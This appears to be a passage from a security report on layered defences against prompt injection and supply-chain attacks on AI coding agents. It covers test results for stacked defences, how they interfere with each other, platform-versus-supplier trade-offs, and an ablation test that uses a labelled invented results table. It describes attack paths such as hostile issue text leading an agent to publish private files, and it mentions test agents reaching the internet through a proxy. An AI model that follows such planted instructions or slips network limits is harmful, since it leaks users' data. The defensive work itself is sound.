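| Defences | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Tailored attacks that succeeded | Same tailored attacks, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Delimiters and ToolFilter | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
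| TaskShield and CommandSans | 50.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.0% |
| Spotlighting, PromptArmor, TaskShield and CommandSans | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 14.0% |

The four defences together stopped every fixed attack, but the agent completed only two of its 40 ordinary tasks with them in place. Its inability to do much may partly explain why the attacks failed. The four defences let through the same share of tailored attacks as the much lighter pair of Delimiters and ToolFilter.

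The stack of four did worse than that pair on another measure, the share of tailored attack runs in which the attack succeeded or the agent changed anything outside itself (39.0% versus 31.0%). This is weak evidence that the longer stack was less safe, because the measure includes legitimate changes, such as sending a message that the user asked for. Each stack also faced different attacks, and with 100 runs per stack, chance could easily produce a gap of eight points.

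The success rates also depend on how strong the attacks were. The pair of TaskShield and CommandSans has the highest attack success rate in the table, but it was tested against the strongest attacks and cut their success by three quarters. The stack of four was tested against weaker attacks and cut their success by less than half.

#### Why the stack of four failed

Three of the researchers examined the 38 ordinary tasks that the agent failed with the four defences combined. They traced six failures to a single defence and 30 to interactions between defences, but couldn't classify the other two.

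Separate trials with pairs of defences show how such interactions happen. Spotlighting adds a marker to text from outside so that the model can distinguish that text from instructions. In one task, it also added the marker to a file's identifier, "3". The agent then tried to open the file using the altered identifier, which matched no file.

Another task required copying the title "Help me" from one file to another. CommandSans removes text that looks like a command, but it ignores anything shorter than eight characters. Spotlighting had run first, and its markers made the title long enough to check, so CommandSans deleted "Help". Running CommandSans first solved the problem. Each defence worked as intended, so testing them separately would not have revealed the fault.

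When Chen and colleagues changed the stack of four controls to record where each piece of text came from, the agent completed 35% of ordinary tasks instead of 5%, and still no fixed attack succeeded. However, 35% is less than half of what the undefended agent completed.

Some combinations did help. Under attack, the agent completed 48.3% of tasks with Delimiters alone, 52.9% with ToolFilter alone and 75.0% with both. Pairs that combined a text defence with a tool restriction or an action check let through an average of 1.7% of fixed attacks, compared with 7.1% for pairs of text defences. This supports choosing controls that work in different ways, although the study included only one tool restriction and one action check.

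All 13 defences act while the agent runs, and most alter or inspect the text that passes through it. The results don't apply directly to a package proxy or a firewall, which never edits the agent's text and so can't corrupt a file identifier. Controls in different places probably have fewer chances to interfere with each other in this way, but Chen and colleagues didn't test that.

### One platform or several suppliers

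Three sellers give buyers somewhat different advice, and each has products that fit its advice.

JFrog's *Agentic Development Security is a Discipline that Starts Before the First Line* makes the fullest case for one platform. JFrog argues that a company can only apply rules to artifacts it holds, so it needs a single inventory of packages, models, skills, plugins and MCP servers. One set of policies then governs both what agents download and what developers release. Auditors can get their evidence from one audit trail, so nobody has to reconcile records from four tools. JFrog says separate tools "bolted together" can't achieve this.

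AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP01 Integrate AI-powered vulnerability scanning across the development lifecycle* similarly recommends scanning. The security team writes its requirements once, and a product called AWS Security Agent applies them to design documents, code changes and running applications.

Snyk's *Is prevention essentially a solved problem?* (2026) recommends four kinds of control at different points: written guidance for the agent, fast scans by fixed rules, review by a language model, and testing the running application by attacking it. Snyk advises adding them one at a time to a company's existing checks, and choosing controls that are easy to adjust or remove. It reports that buyers hesitate to make irreversible commitments because agents and harnesses sometimes change from one quarter to the next. This partly weakens the case for one platform. However, Snyk's advice supports using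 several kinds of control, which one supplier could provide, and Snyk itself sells two of the four.

Parts of the case for a platform are strong. After a malicious package gets in, a team with one inventory and one log can find the affected machines faster than one that has to match records from several products. A supplier can also test its own controls together before selling them, which might have prevented many of the failures Chen and colleagues found. Controls from one supplier can pass warnings to each other more easily, as AgentWard's layers do.

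Buyers who have the source code can repair some of the gaps between products. Chen and colleagues turned their findings into 11 rules and gave them to the coding agent Codex, which used them to repair six other pairs of defences. With the repaired pairs, an agent completed all of its ordinary tasks, compared with 85.4% when Codex had the source code but not the rules. The test used only eight ordinary tasks for each pair.

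The main objection to a single platform is that a stolen administrator account, a faulty update or a flaw in the policy software could disable every function at once. JFrog builds all the stages it describes on its package server, Artifactory. OpenAI's test agents reached the internet through Artifactory, which was acting as a proxy. OpenAI's network design contributed to that failure, and another supplier's server could have had similar flaws. But if the same server had also held the release checks and the audit log, an investigator would have had reason to doubt all of them.

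Another objection is that the platforms do not cover the whole problem. The stages JFrog describes end at release, while Snyk and AWS concentrate on finding flaws in code and applications. An agent can follow malicious instructions in a stranger's bug report even if every package is genuine, because the report does not come through a package registry. A company that bought any of these products would still need to restrict the agent's tool calls, credentials and network access.

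Buying from several suppliers doesn't guarantee that controls are independent either. Two scanners may rely on the same language model, the same list of known malware or the same cloud account. A single product can also give different results from one run to the next. Snyk reports that when a model reviewed the same code five times, nearly half of the problems it found on its own appeared in only one of the five reviews. Because the supplier's name is a poor guide to whether two controls will fail together, buyers should ask which models, data, accounts and update channels the controls share.

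Better evidence would come from a field comparison that followed many similar organisations over the same period, some with one platform and some with separate products, and counted incidents, losses and wrongly blocked work. The four experiments all took place in test environments, and JFrog, Snyk and AWS cite no field comparison to support their advice. A field comparison would also be hard to interpret, because an organisation with a large security team may buy more products and also notice more of its incidents. More products could then appear to cause more incidents.

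A reasonable compromise for the example company is to share information between controls but keep enforcement separate. It can keep one inventory and one searchable log, with a copy of the log on another system. The firewall, the credential broker and the key that signs releases should have different administrators. One supplier can provide several of these, as long as no single account or update can disable them all.

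### A test that buyers can run

A buyer can find out how much its controls depend on each other by disabling them one at a time. The coverage matrix let the company do this on paper. A live test can also reveal dependencies that nobody wrote down.

1. Set up a closed copy of the agent with dummy credentials, and prepare a harmless imitation of each attack path. For example, an issue could ask the agent to publish a marked line from a private file.
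2. Run every imitation with all the controls on, and record which control stops it.
3. Disable one control by making it approve everything. Simply switching it off can mislead, because a package proxy that is down blocks every download and makes the agent look safe.
4. Run the imitations again, along with a set of ordinary tasks. Record what stops each attack now and how many ordinary tasks the agent completes.
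5. Restore the control, check that it works, and move on to the next one.

Here are invented results for the coding agent, assuming that the shared test database now has its own rule against resets.

| Disabled control | Malicious package version | Skill changed after approval | Hostile text in an issue | Out-of-scope action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Package proxy | Launcher | Harness | Harness |
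| Package proxy | Trial installation in staging | Launcher | Harness | Harness |
| Launcher | Package proxy | Firewall | Harness | Harness |
| Harness | Package proxy | Launcher | Nothing | Database rule |
| Firewall | Package proxy | Launcher | Harness | Harness |

With the harness disabled, nothing stops the hostile issue, because the firewall and the token both allow public replies. The company could add a filter on outgoing replies that runs outside the harness, and then repeat the test.

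The firewall is the only control that stops the altered skill when the launcher fails, even though disabling the firewall alone changes nothing in the table. If the company disables both, the skill's script can send private code to any address. This matters more if one event could disable both. If the same administrator account controls them, the company should treat them as one control.

Buyers should therefore also test what happens when they disable something that several controls share, such as an account, a settings file or a language model. For a platform, this means disabling all of its functions at once, as a thief with the administrator's password could, and checking whether anything else still stops each attack.

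Testing each of the five rows against each of the four attack paths ten times takes 200 attacked runs. Ten runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 26%, so a test of this size can find a missing second control but can't measure how reliable the remaining controls are. A few runs are enough to test a firewall or a digest check, but testing a control that relies on a model's judgment takes hundreds.

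Chen and colleagues recommend comparing a complete stack of controls with smaller versions on the same tasks and fixed attacks, then attacking the complete stack with methods designed for it. A buyer can do the same by letting testers adapt each attack to the controls still on. If disabling a control never changes the outcome of an attack, even when other controls are also disabled, and the agent completes more ordinary tasks without it, the buyer can consider dropping it. The buyer should first check that the test included the kind of attack the control was meant to stop.
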